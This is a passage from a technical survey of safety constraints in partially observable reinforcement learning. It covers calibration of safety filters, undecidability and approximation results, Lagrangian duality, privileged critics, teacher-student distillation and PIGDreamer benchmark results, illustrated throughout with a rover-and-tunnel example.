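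Their method applies the tail measure only to the immediate cost, so the factor 1/α does not compound. In planners that apply the measure to the next belief at every step, the error bound is multiplied by 1/α each time. With α = 0.1, the bound grows by a factor of 100,000 over five steps.

Another remedy is to plan for the worst case over a set of models. If the sensor's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the worst expected cost after "clear" is 4, so a rover with a limit of 3 at every belief stays out. This prevents the violation if the accuracy is 60%, but if it is 80%, the rover needlessly loses g/2 in expected reward. If the accuracy is outside the range, the calculated worst case may be too low.

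LAMBDA, an earlier agent that Hogewind and colleagues compare with their own agent, Safe SLAC, applies this idea to images. It samples several world models that fit the data, simulates each one, and trains its cost estimate on the worst result. Hogewind and colleagues observe that this pessimism leaves part of the cost budget unused. On one task, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA's reward, but earned more with further training. On another task, LAMBDA took about 13 hours to train and Safe SLAC took about 10.

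### Calibration against known failures

Conformal calibration uses examples of actual harm to set a filter's threshold. The designer collects hazardous actions that the filter wasn't trained on and records the danger score it gives each one. The threshold is then set so that only a chosen share of these actions score below it, and the filter refuses any action at or above it. If new hazards come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the filter will miss about that share of them, however poor its scores are.

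Poor scores make the filter refuse more safe actions. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used 50 spills to calibrate their rice-pouring robots to a miss rate of 12%. The camera-only robot then had to stop when the predicted spill probability was 2% or more, compared with 24% for the robot with touch. Both robots poured from a full bottle in 14% of trials, but the camera-only robot poured from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch.

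The chosen miss rate is an average over all hazards, so the rate for a particular kind can be much higher. Mootz and colleagues calibrated three filters to miss 2% of hazards in the maze. The last column shows how often the ball reached its goal when a planner used each filter.

| Basis of the filter | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
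| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The first filter met its overall target but missed almost one in six of the hazards caused by the block. In a maze where blocks caused most hazards, its overall miss rate would be far above 2%.

Optimisation alone can cause such a shift. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and the guarantee doesn't yet extend to the actions a planner proposes. With no filter, 37% of the planner's episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% with the block. The first filter cut these to 1% and 3%. With only 150 episodes, few contacts remained, but most were with the block, the hazard missing from the latent state.

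### Barrier functions on beliefs

A barrier function measures how far a system is from an unsafe region. The controller limits how fast that distance can shrink, and tightens the limit as the distance approaches zero, so the system never crosses the boundary. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) defines a barrier function on the belief and combines it with conformal prediction. Earlier versions guaranteed safety at each moment separately, whereas this one gives a probability of staying safe throughout a finite period. The controller solves only a small optimisation problem at each moment, so it works in real time even when a belief has more than 10,000 dimensions.

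*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) instead applies the barrier to an estimate of the state and enlarges every obstacle to allow for estimation error. If the error bound holds over the whole period with probability 1 − α, the true state avoids the real obstacles with at least that probability. Unlike a limit on belief cost, this gives a guarantee about actual harm, but it depends on the error bound remaining valid in use.

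Observations cause a separate difficulty for barriers on beliefs. The controller can steer the belief as it changes gradually between observations, but a new observation changes it at once. A "rocky" report raises the belief cost of tunnel A from 5 to 8, and no control input can prevent that jump. The controller therefore has to stay far enough below the limit to leave room for such jumps, or accept that an observation may put it over.

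### What deployed systems would have to record

These studies took place in simulators and laboratories, where researchers could set the hidden state or measure it afterwards. To find the gap between belief cost and true harm in a deployed system, the operator would have to record the belief cost of each action before the outcome is known, then measure the harm by other means. For the rover, that means inspecting the wheels after a random sample of runs, including runs with no sign of damage, because incident reports alone would leave out harm that nobody noticed.

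The comparison should group actions by their predicted cost, because errors can cancel out in an overall average. A rover that always enters tunnel A with the wrong sensor model predicts the right average cost, 5, even though its predictions after "clear" and "rocky" reports are both wrong. It would also help to test a random sample of the actions the planner considered, where this is safe, and compare them with the actions it chose. If the chosen actions turn out worse than predicted and the others don't, optimisation is probably widening the gap between predicted cost and actual harm.

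The amount of data needed to check a predicted rate of harm depends mostly on how rare the harm is. If the predicted rate of rocks after "clear" reports is 20% and the true rate is 40%, about 36 inspections would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a predicted failure rate of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.2%, the same chance would require about 10,000.

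## Which constraints can be computed and guaranteed

Inspections can show that an agent has broken its limit, but only after the harm is done. Guaranteeing in advance that the agent will stay within its limit requires a proof about the method that chose the policy. How strong a proof researchers can give depends mainly on how many steps the agent plans for and how much of its history matters.

### Unlimited time

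Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that several basic questions about POMDPs are undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Each question is whether some policy can beat a given threshold over an unlimited number of steps. The threshold may apply to total reward (discounted or undiscounted), average reward per step, or the probability of avoiding bad states.

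The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each one. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) recounts that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string takes it to a goal state with at least a given probability. An agent without sensors faces the same problem, with actions in place of letters, because it must choose its whole sequence of actions without feedback. An algorithm that worked for every POMDP would therefore also work for every automaton, so no such algorithm exists.

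A cost limit raises the same difficulty. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a designer can replace each cost C with a reward of 1 − C. Therefore, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy has an expected discounted cost below a given limit. Ho and colleagues' constraint includes this problem as the special case in which the limit applies only at the initial belief, so it has no fully general solution either, and their planner, ARCS, may never stop.

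Discounting makes this less serious in practice for a designer who can accept a small margin of error. With γ = 0.9, all the costs after the first 44 steps add up to less than 0.1. A planner that searches 44 steps ahead can in principle find the lowest achievable cost to within 0.1, and a deeper search narrows the margin. If the limit is 5 and the lowest achievable cost is 4.8, a deep enough search will find a policy clearly within the limit. If the lowest achievable cost is exactly 5, the search may go on forever without finding a policy below 5 or ruling one out.

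Without discounting, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of eventually reaching a goal for every POMDP, as Madani and colleagues state in the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* does give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of never entering a bad state. So a designer can estimate a robot's best chance of staying safe over unlimited time, but may be unable to estimate its best chance of finishing its task.

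*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that questions about probability thresholds stay undecidable even when the agent is restricted to a finite memory, if there is no limit on the memory's size.

Almost-sure safety is decidable, but some other requirements that must hold with probability 1 are not. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) studies the long-run share of time that an agent spends in good states. An algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some finite-memory policy makes this share 100% with probability 1, but no algorithm can always decide whether some policy makes it more than 50% with probability 1.

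### A fixed number of steps

If the number of steps is finite, a planner can in principle list and compare every deterministic plan, but there may be far too many to do this in practice. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several kinds of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy close to the best one unless certain classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different, such as P and NP, are the same.

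*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) studies plans with a small, fixed number of steps, such as those of a self-driving car that looks a few seconds ahead. Without a constraint, an ordinary search solves these problems in polynomial time. The paper proves that a limit on expected cost or on the probability of failure makes them NP-hard, even with only two steps and a fully visible state.

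The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone packs items with the greatest possible total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose a rover's first move takes it to one of 50 caves at random. It sees which cave it has reached and decides whether to enter. A deterministic plan must specify in advance which caves the rover would enter. Each chosen cave adds some expected reward and uses some of the cost limit, just as each item in a knapsack has a value and a weight.

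The problem is hard because the plan must give a definite yes or no for each cave. If the rover may decide at random, for example by entering a cave with probability 0.4, the problem becomes a linear program, which is easy to solve. But Khonji and colleagues argue that users rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems, so their method keeps plans deterministic and accepts slightly less reward.

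The algorithm first rounds the rewards to limit the number of possible reward totals. It then works through the tree of possible histories and records the lowest expected cost at which a plan can reach each total. The rounding doesn't affect the costs, so the chosen plan's expected cost is still within the limit. Its reward is at least 1 − ε times the best that any deterministic plan can earn within that limit. The designer chooses ε, and the running time grows polynomially with 1/ε and the size of the tree.

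The tree grows very quickly with the number of steps. With four actions and five observations, it contains 1,684 possible decisions for three steps and about 2 × 10¹² for ten. The plan may also end early because it has used up its allowance, so the agent needs a safe way to stop. Khonji and colleagues give the example of an underwater glider that can float to the surface at any time.

### When a price on cost loses nothing

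Many methods for the first view replace the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost. This loses nothing if the following equation holds, where V_R(π) and V_C(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − ĉ)]
= min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − ĉ)]

The first line is the constrained problem, because the multiplier can grow without bound, which rules out any policy over the limit. The second is the problem a multiplier method solves, finding the best policy for each multiplier and then the multiplier that gives the lowest value. Strong duality means that the two values are equal, and the duality gap is any difference between them.

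Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for agents that see the state, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) extends this zero-gap property, called strong duality, to hidden states and to teams. In that setting, Slater's condition ensures that an optimal Lagrange multiplier exists, and either the best policy uses the whole limit or this multiplier is zero. A follow-up, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), uses the result to build a learning method that works with approximate summaries of the history.

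These results rely on randomised policies. For the rover with one sensor reading and a limit of 3, allowing only deterministic policies leaves a gap of 0.25g, where g is the extra reward in tunnel A, and allowing randomised policies removes that gap.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that deterministic policies also have no gap if probability is spread smoothly over a continuous range of states. Constrained POMDPs don't normally meet that condition.

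Slater's condition also excludes a limit of zero, since no policy can have a cost below zero. The third view therefore needs other methods, such as shields. Even with a positive limit, the optimal Lagrange multiplier can be very large if the limit is close to the lowest achievable cost. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Zaccaria and colleagues bound the multiplier by 1 ÷ ((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is how far some policy's cost falls below the limit. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 100 if ξ is 0.1 and 1,000 if ξ is 0.01.

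### Remembering only the last few steps

With no time limit, an agent can have infinitely many histories. Zaccaria and colleagues avoid this by limiting the policy to the last l actions and l + 1 observations. There are finitely many such windows, so their method treats each one as a visible state in an ordinary constrained problem. To calculate the cost of an action, it computes a belief from the window alone, as if the window began at the start of the run.

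This short-memory model is inaccurate if older observations still matter, so Zaccaria and colleagues assume that old information fades. When two agents with different histories take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − κ times its previous value. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. After l such steps, the belief based on the window is within (1 − κ)ˡ of the belief based on the full history.

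The error in expected cost follows from this distance. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the wrong belief changes the expected cost of a step by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ. It also changes the predicted probabilities of the next observation by up to the same total amount, and each of those errors can affect all later costs, which add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Together, the two effects contribute at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ) per step. Adding these contributions over all steps, with discounting, brings in another factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ):

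δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

The true expected cost of any short-memory policy is therefore within δ(l) of its cost in the model. If the designer lowers the limit from ĉ to ĉ − δ(l), every policy that meets the lowered limit in the model also meets the original limit in the real problem. The lowered limit can be met if some policy in the real problem has a cost more than 2δ(l) below the original limit. Otherwise, it may be impossible to meet.

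Long windows keep the error small but make the table of windows very large. The figures below use κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, five observations and four actions.

| Steps remembered | Largest error in expected cost, δ(l) | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | about 840,000 |
| 8 | 0.78 | about 10¹¹ |
| 11 | 0.098 | about 10¹⁵ |

No policy can have a total cost above 10 here, so the bound for four steps gives no information. With eleven steps, the error falls below 0.1, but the policy then needs an entry for each of about 10¹⁵ windows, far too many to store or learn one by one.

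The guarantee on reward is weaker still. If the safest policy has a cost 0.475 below the limit, a window of eleven steps ensures only that the best reward in the tightened model is within about 7.1 of the true best. The maximum possible reward is 10, so this guarantee is almost useless. A longer window would improve it but would require an even larger table.

The assumption that old information fades is also wrong for many of the most important hazards. Rocks in a cave don't move, so the rover's first reading is as informative as its latest. Suppose one rover has had one more "clear" report than "rocky" reports, and another has had two more. Their probabilities of rocks are 0.2 and about 0.06. If both then read "rocky", the probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.2, and the distance between the beliefs grows from 0.14 to 0.3. The method works better for hidden states that change often, such as the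 position of a robot that slips as it moves, than for permanent facts.

### A guarantee for the average over training

Zaccaria and colleagues' algorithm learns a policy for the short-memory model by alternating between two updates. The first makes actions more likely when their estimated reward minus λ times their estimated cost is high. The second adjusts λ, as in other Lagrangian methods.

The algorithm produces K policies over K rounds. The main theorem bounds how far their average reward falls short of the best possible and how far their average cost exceeds the limit. One part of each bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. More rounds don't reduce the rest, which comes from the short memory and from errors in estimating costs and rewards. According to Zaccaria and colleagues, these are the first bounds for learning in a constrained POMDP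 that cover reward and cost together after a finite number of rounds.

The guarantee covers the average cost of the policies the agent tries, not the cost of each one. With a limit of 1, a sequence of policies whose costs alternate between 0 and 2 meets the limit on average, although every second policy has twice the permitted cost. The early policies may have especially high costs because λ starts at zero, so the first update ignores cost. The final policy, which a designer would normally deploy, has no guarantee either. Zaccaria and colleagues name safe exploration and a guarantee for the final policy as future work.

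A designer can still use the guarantee by keeping all K policies and drawing one at random before each run, as in the algorithm's evaluation. The expected cost before the draw is then the average that the theorem covers. But some runs will use a policy whose expected cost is well over the limit, offset by lower-cost policies on other runs, as the first view allows.

### The gridworld results

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 49-cell grid from their planning experiment, where the agent makes one of four moves and receives one of five observations. In that experiment, hiding the state lowered the reward under the limit by about 18%, from 4.162 to 3.426.

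Those figures come from planners that had an exact model. The planner with noisy observations also used the full history and met the limit by randomly choosing between two policies at the start of each run. The learning algorithm did worse. The table shows its average results after 10,000 rounds, along with the excess cost when it learned without a constraint.

| Steps remembered | Average reward | Cost above the limit | Cost above the limit without a constraint |
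|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

Longer memory increased the reward and reduced the excess cost, as the theory predicts. But even with four steps of memory, the average cost was about a third over the limit, and the reward was below 3.426.

Zaccaria and colleagues used the original limit in these runs instead of the tightened one, because they did not assume that κ was known. With a memory of four steps, κ would have to be above about 0.76 for the tightened limit to be positive. In separate runs with a memory of three steps, they lowered the limit by hand to as little as 0.336, which reduced both the true cost and the reward.

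They also tested the step sizes that the theorem requires. At 1,000 rounds, the policy updates were at least 380 times smaller than in the main runs. The excess cost fell further, but the reward improved much more slowly. The settings that worked best in practice therefore lacked the full guarantee.

### An exact solution for shared radio channels

A constrained POMDP can be much easier to solve if it has the right structure. Chen, Zhao and Swami (2008), in *Joint Design and Separation Principle for Opportunistic Spectrum Access*, found an exact solution for a device that uses radio channels when their licensed users are silent. In each time slot, the device picks a channel, checks it with an imperfect sensor and decides whether to transmit. The goal is to send as much data as possible while keeping the probability of a collision, given that a licensed user is transmitting, at or below a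 limit ζ.

This limit applies to every channel and slot, conditional on the channel being busy. A limit on the overall probability of a collision would protect users who rarely transmit less well. If a user transmits 10% of the time, an overall limit of 5% would allow collisions with half of its transmissions.

The device can adjust its sensor to miss fewer busy channels, but the sensor then raises more false alarms on idle ones. If the sensor's miss rate is fixed, the best policy usually has to randomise. With ζ = 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the device should transmit after half of its "idle" readings. With a miss rate of 2%, it should transmit after every "idle" reading and after about 3% of "busy" ones.

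If the device can adjust the sensor, the best choice is simpler. Chen and colleagues prove that the device should set the miss rate to exactly ζ, transmit after every "idle" reading and stay silent after every "busy" one. This meets the collision limit whichever channel the device picks, so choosing channels becomes an unconstrained POMDP. They call this two-step solution a separation principle.

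Here, transmitting whenever the limit allows brings both the most data and the most information about the channel. The receiver acknowledges each successful transmission, which proves that the channel was idle. If no acknowledgement arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the channel was busy or the device stayed silent. In most other POMDPs, maximising the immediate reward is a mistake, because the agent may need to give up some reward to gain information.

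The collision limit also holds if the device has the wrong model of when licensed users transmit, because collisions depend only on the sensor's miss rate and the rule for transmitting. The device does need the correct miss rate. In simulations with three channels, errors of up to 20% in the traffic model reduced the data sent by less than 4% and didn't affect the collision rate.

This guarantee differs from a limit on the collision probability at every belief. Suppose a channel is busy with probability 0.95, the miss rate is 5% and the false alarm rate is 20%. After an "idle" reading, the channel is still busy with probability 0.54, yet the device transmits under the rule. The licensed user still gets the promised protection, because the device collides with only 5% of the licensed user's transmissions.

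The solution extends to several channels at once if the device decides how to sense and use each channel independently of the others. Deciding independently can waste useful information. Even when the channels are unrelated, the device can sometimes do better by coordinating its decisions, for example by giving up a poor channel to learn more about a good one.

### Guarantees by type of constraint

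| Constraint | What is guaranteed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost from the start, unlimited steps | No algorithm can always decide whether some policy is below the limit (Madani and colleagues) | None that would help: the result holds even with an exact model |
| Expected cost or failure probability from the start, few steps | The plan meets the limit, with reward close to that of the best deterministic plan (Khonji and colleagues) | Exact model; small, fixed number of steps |
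| Expected cost from the start, learned with short memory | The average cost of all policies tried exceeds the limit by at most a known bound (Zaccaria and colleagues) | Old information fades at a known rate; some policy is well below the limit; estimates are accurate |
| Expected cost at every belief | The limit holds after every reachable history for a stated number of steps (Ho and colleagues) | Exact model; one kind of cost; enough time to search |
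| Almost-sure safety | No run ends in failure (Carr, Junges and colleagues) | The model includes every possible transition and observation; a safe policy exists from the start |
| Collision probability when a channel is busy | The limit holds in every slot, and the device sends as much data as possible (Chen and colleagues) | Adjustable sensor with a known miss rate; one channel at a time; reliable acknowledgements; a correct traffic model for the most data, but not for the limit |

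## Training on true costs that the deployed agent cannot see

Many of the methods behind these guarantees need an exact model. A designer who has only a simulator usually trains the agent by trial and error instead. The simulator tracks the full state, so it can compute the true cost of every action, while the policy chooses actions from observations alone. The cost signal is no longer available after deployment.

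### What a standard benchmark shows the agent

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) presents simulated tasks that work this way. In the Goal tasks, a robot has to keep reaching new targets for 1,000 steps while avoiding circular hazards and vases. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the robot gets 16 distance readings for the target, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases, each with a range of 3. Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, but the vase carries no cost. Level 2 has ten of each, and both carry costs. The readings don't show which objects carry costs, so the robot has to learn this from the cost signal.

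According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, a robot within a hazard's radius r incurs a cost of c × (r − d) for that step, where d is its distance from the hazard's centre and c is a constant. The simulator calculates d from the true positions, not from the robot's readings. With r = 0.2 and c = 1, a robot 0.05 from the centre incurs a cost of 0.15, and a robot 0.21 away incurs none.

In the sample code on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page, the simulator returns the observation, the reward and the cost as separate items after each action. The sample observation consists of 12 numbers from motion sensors and 16 distance readings. The policy therefore doesn't receive the cost unless a researcher passes it on.

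The distance sensors leave little hidden from the robot. At level 1 the objects start within a square 3 units wide, so a range of 3 covers most of it, although Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page stresses that the sensors give only local information. Each set of readings also ignores other kinds of object, so a vase can't hide the hazard behind it. Versions with a camera are harder, because the robot can't see hazards behind itself. *HASARD* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark based on vision, gives Safety-Gymnasium a mixed mark for partial observability. A robot with a camera can still often find a hazard by turning round, whereas the rover can never be sure from its noisy sensor whether there are rocks in tunnel A.

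### The case for true costs

Suppose a designer trains the rover in thousands of simulated caves and assigns a cost of 10 whenever its wheels hit rocks. If the simulated sensor is right 80% of the time, the average cost of entering after a "clear" report will approach 2, and nobody has to calculate a belief. If the sensor is right only 60% of the time, the average will approach 4, even if the designer thinks the accuracy is 80%. The limit then applies to the actual harm, so an error in the agent's belief can't hide a violation during training. Hogewind and colleagues relied on this when they replaced their camera-based agent's biased cost estimates with the simulator's true costs.

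This approach requires an accurate simulator instead of an accurate belief. Rocks must be as likely in the simulated caves as in real ones, and the simulated sensor must have the same errors as the real one.

Averaging the cost over training runs also limits only the expected cost from the start of a run. To enforce the limit at every belief, the designer would have to average separately over the runs that share each history, but long histories rarely repeat. A network can generalise across similar histories, as ConstrainedZero's network does with its failure labels, but its estimates may be wrong.

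### A critic that sees the state

Many learning algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts future reward. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. When the problem has a cost limit, a second critic predicts future cost. The designer deploys only the actor, so the critics can use the simulator's state during training. This design is called an asymmetric actor-critic.

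Training with information that the deployed agent cannot see can greatly improve its performance. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL (2026)* tested a controller that had no memory and no information about which thrusters had failed. Giving the true fault state to the critic alone raised the controller's success rate from 4.8% to 66.4% in one test.

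However, the state doesn't include what the agent has learned. Suppose tunnel A is rocky and the rover enters only after a "clear" reading. It will then incur a cost of 10 if it has read "clear" and none if it has read "rocky". A critic given only the state has to predict the same cost in both cases, which is the average, about 2. Because this prediction doesn't change when the rover takes a reading, the critic gives the rover no credit for taking one.

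Baisero and Amato (2021) proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that this is a general problem. The value of a state depends on which histories led to it, and there is no single natural way to weight histories of different lengths, so the value is often not well defined. When it is well defined, it can still be biased, because two histories may lead to the same belief but make the agent act differently. Averaging state values over that belief gives both histories the same value, even if their true values differ.

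Their remedy is a critic that sees both the history h and the state s. Its values average to the correct one:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(h, s)

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. In two of the tasks, the agent had to visit a priest to find out which exit led to heaven, and it learned to do this only when trained with the critic that had both inputs. The state-only critic did well on just one task and failed completely on four.

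They also argue that, in theory, a state drawn at random from the correct belief would help the critic as much as the true state, because both give the same average. They suggest that the state helps because it is a convenient summary of the history, which makes the critic easier to train. If so, a privileged critic mainly speeds up learning, and any protection against a wrong belief comes from training on the true costs.

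Later theory fits this view. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied agents with imperfect memory. A rover that remembers only its latest reading can't distinguish "clear, clear" from "rocky, clear", although the probability of rocks is about 0.06 after the first and 0.5 after the second. They proved, for linear critics, that giving the critic the state removes the errors this confusion causes in its training, though the rover's own memory remains just as limited.

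Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, showed that the ordinary algorithm can need an impractical number of training runs even with the history added to the critic. Their version averages the critic's values over a learned belief and needs far fewer runs.

The critic may not need the full history or the full state. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues proved that the state and the actor's memory are enough to avoid bias, because the actor's future choices depend on the past only through that memory. Critics with well-chosen partial information matched or beat critics with full information in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025).

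Removing the bias doesn't always matter much. Louette and colleagues trained a simulated drone to catch another drone using a camera. In an open arena, a critic given only the state did about as well as theirs. When a wall could hide the target, their critic did slightly better, but the pursuing drone still hit the wall in roughly 35% to 40% of episodes with every critic that learned the task. The experiment penalized crashes rather than setting a cost limit, and most of this theory also concerns only reward.

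### A student that copies its teacher

Another common design trains two policies. A teacher first learns the task with access to the state, which makes learning much easier. A student then learns to predict the teacher's actions from observations, and the designer deploys the student.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, describe the policy that an ideal student would learn. After history h, it takes each action as often as the teacher would, averaged over the states that the belief considers possible:

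student(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) × teacher(a | s)

Suppose the rover's teacher enters tunnel A only when it is clear, so the teacher's cost is always 0. After a "clear" report, the tunnel is clear with probability 0.8, so the student enters with probability 0.8. Entering then has a belief cost of 2, for an expected cost of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. After a "rocky" report, the student enters with probability 0.2 at a belief cost of 8, so the expected cost is again 1.6.

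| Policy | Enters after "clear" | Enters after "rocky" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that sees the tunnel | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Student that matches these frequencies | 80% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Student that copies the more frequent action | 100% | 0% | 1 |

All three policies enter tunnel A on half of all runs, so they earn the same average reward. Someone who sees only the sensor reports could not tell the first two apart by their actions. Yet the teacher would meet any cost limit, including zero, while a student that copies it perfectly exceeds a limit of 1.5. Copying the more frequent action does less damage here, but that rule ignores how bad the damage is, so the student would still enter after every "clear" report if hitting rocks cost 10,000.

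The student does worse if it has to decide whether to take a reading. The teacher never needs the sensor, so the student never learns to use it. Without a reading, the student enters half the time at a belief cost of 5, for an expected cost of 2.5.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a similar example with a goal in one of two corners. The teacher walks straight to the goal, while the student moves left or right at random until it can see a corner. Cai and colleagues prove that, in a one-step problem with two states like the rover's, a student can remain worse than the best policy even with unlimited training data. With a sensor as informative as the rover's, the shortfall can be about a tenth of the maximum reward.

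Copying the teacher works when the student can infer the state. Cai and colleagues prove that it is efficient if the first observation reveals the state and each later state can be determined from the previous state, the action and the new observation. Song and colleagues tested less ideal conditions with simulated walking robots. As they added motor noise, copying performed worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the teacher with extra noise sometimes produced a better student.

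Other methods make the teacher easier to copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises the teacher for actions that its student can't predict. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a grid task in which the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route needs no turning, so it has to learn to turn towards obstacles so that the student can see them. *RAIL* (2026) also trains teachers to be easier to copy. According to the paper, a student's errors can otherwise lead it into unfamiliar situations from which it can't recover.

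The designer can also continue training the student on its own true costs. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics (2026)* recommends further training on the task reward as one option and stresses that the student has to pass the final evaluation. For the rover, the designer would discover the student's cost of 1.6 by measuring it in the simulator before deployment.

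### PIGDreamer

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, combine privileged critics with world models. Their formulation, the asymmetric constrained POMDP, calculates values as if the agent could see the state, then averages them over the belief:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

V(b) = Σₛ b(s) V(s)

They prove that this value is never lower than the standard one, and conclude that privileged information leads to better policies. But the formula gives the value for an agent that will see the state when it acts. Suppose tunnel A is equally likely to be clear or rocky, with a reward of 12 if clear and 0 if rocky. Tunnel B always has a reward of 10, and the rover has no sensor. The formula gives 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, but the rover can't average more than 10.

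Huang and colleagues also conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. Their argument applies the same inequality to cost, so it compares the highest costs that the two kinds of agent could incur. An agent trying to hit rocks would do more damage if it could see them. For any given policy and a correct belief, though, the expected cost is the same with or without privileged information. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), a later paper on a similar method, notes that a detailed theoretical justification for asymmetric world models is still missing.

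The algorithm is designed more carefully than this theory. It trains one world model on camera images and another on privileged information, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. Training also pulls the camera model's internal state towards a richer one that combines both sources. The two models then predict 15 steps ahead together. The actor chooses each action from the camera model's state alone, while the critics receive both models' states, including the one the actor uses. A Lagrangian penalty discourages predicted cost. The actor learns only from these predicted runs, so the simulator's true costs reach it through a learned predictor. After training, only the camera model and the actor are used.

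Huang and colleagues used a cost limit of 2 per episode. On Guard, a benchmark with walking robots, they compared PIGDreamer with SafeDreamer, which has no privileged information, and with three methods that have it. Distill-Dreamer copies a teacher. Informed-Dreamer learns to predict the privileged information from images. Scaffolder also gives this information to the critics and uses a privileged actor to explore. Ghosts are hazards that move. Each entry shows reward, then cost.

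| Method | Ant, hazards | Ant, ghosts | Humanoid, hazards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 2.54 / 1.00 | 10.67 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 10.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 |
| Distill-Dreamer | 1.32 / 10.52 | 0.50 / 1.02 | 1.41 / 24.07 | 1.08 / 11.87 |
| Informed-Dreamer | 1.32 / 0.03 | 10.09 / 2.54 | −1.60 / 10.72 | 3.27 / 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | 1.86 / 0.04 | 6.15 / 0.83 | 2.13 / 13.14 | 3.38 / 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | 14.18 / 0.92 | 15.76 / 2.28 | 2.09 / 10.56 | 10.68 / 4.59 |

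On this benchmark, privileged information improved the agent's performance without making it safer. PIGDreamer's average reward was 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, and training took 28% longer. Its average cost was no lower, and on the humanoid task its cost was five times the limit.

Safety results were better on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, but the reported costs are inconsistent. The last column comes from a separate comparison with older algorithms.

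| Task | Student copying a teacher | PIGDreamer | PIGDreamer, separate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 6.59 / 4.54 | 11.61 / 1.31 | not included |
| CarGoal1 | 11.74 / 3.08 | 17.37 / 0.93 | 14.5 / 4.2 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 10.21 / 3.47 | 10.99 / 1.17 | 18.2 / 6.8 |
| PointPush1 | 12.26 / 12.37 | 17.10 / 1.15 | 15.6 / 0.4 |
| PointButton1 | 6.77 / 11.12 | 5.97 / 2.01 | 9.6 / 12.5 |

In the middle column, PIGDreamer meets the limit or slightly exceeds it. In the last column, it exceeds the limit on three of four tasks. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their claim of near-zero cost is doubtful. The older algorithms had average costs of 25 to 39, but their limit was 25, so comparing them with PIGDreamer shows little about which method is safer.

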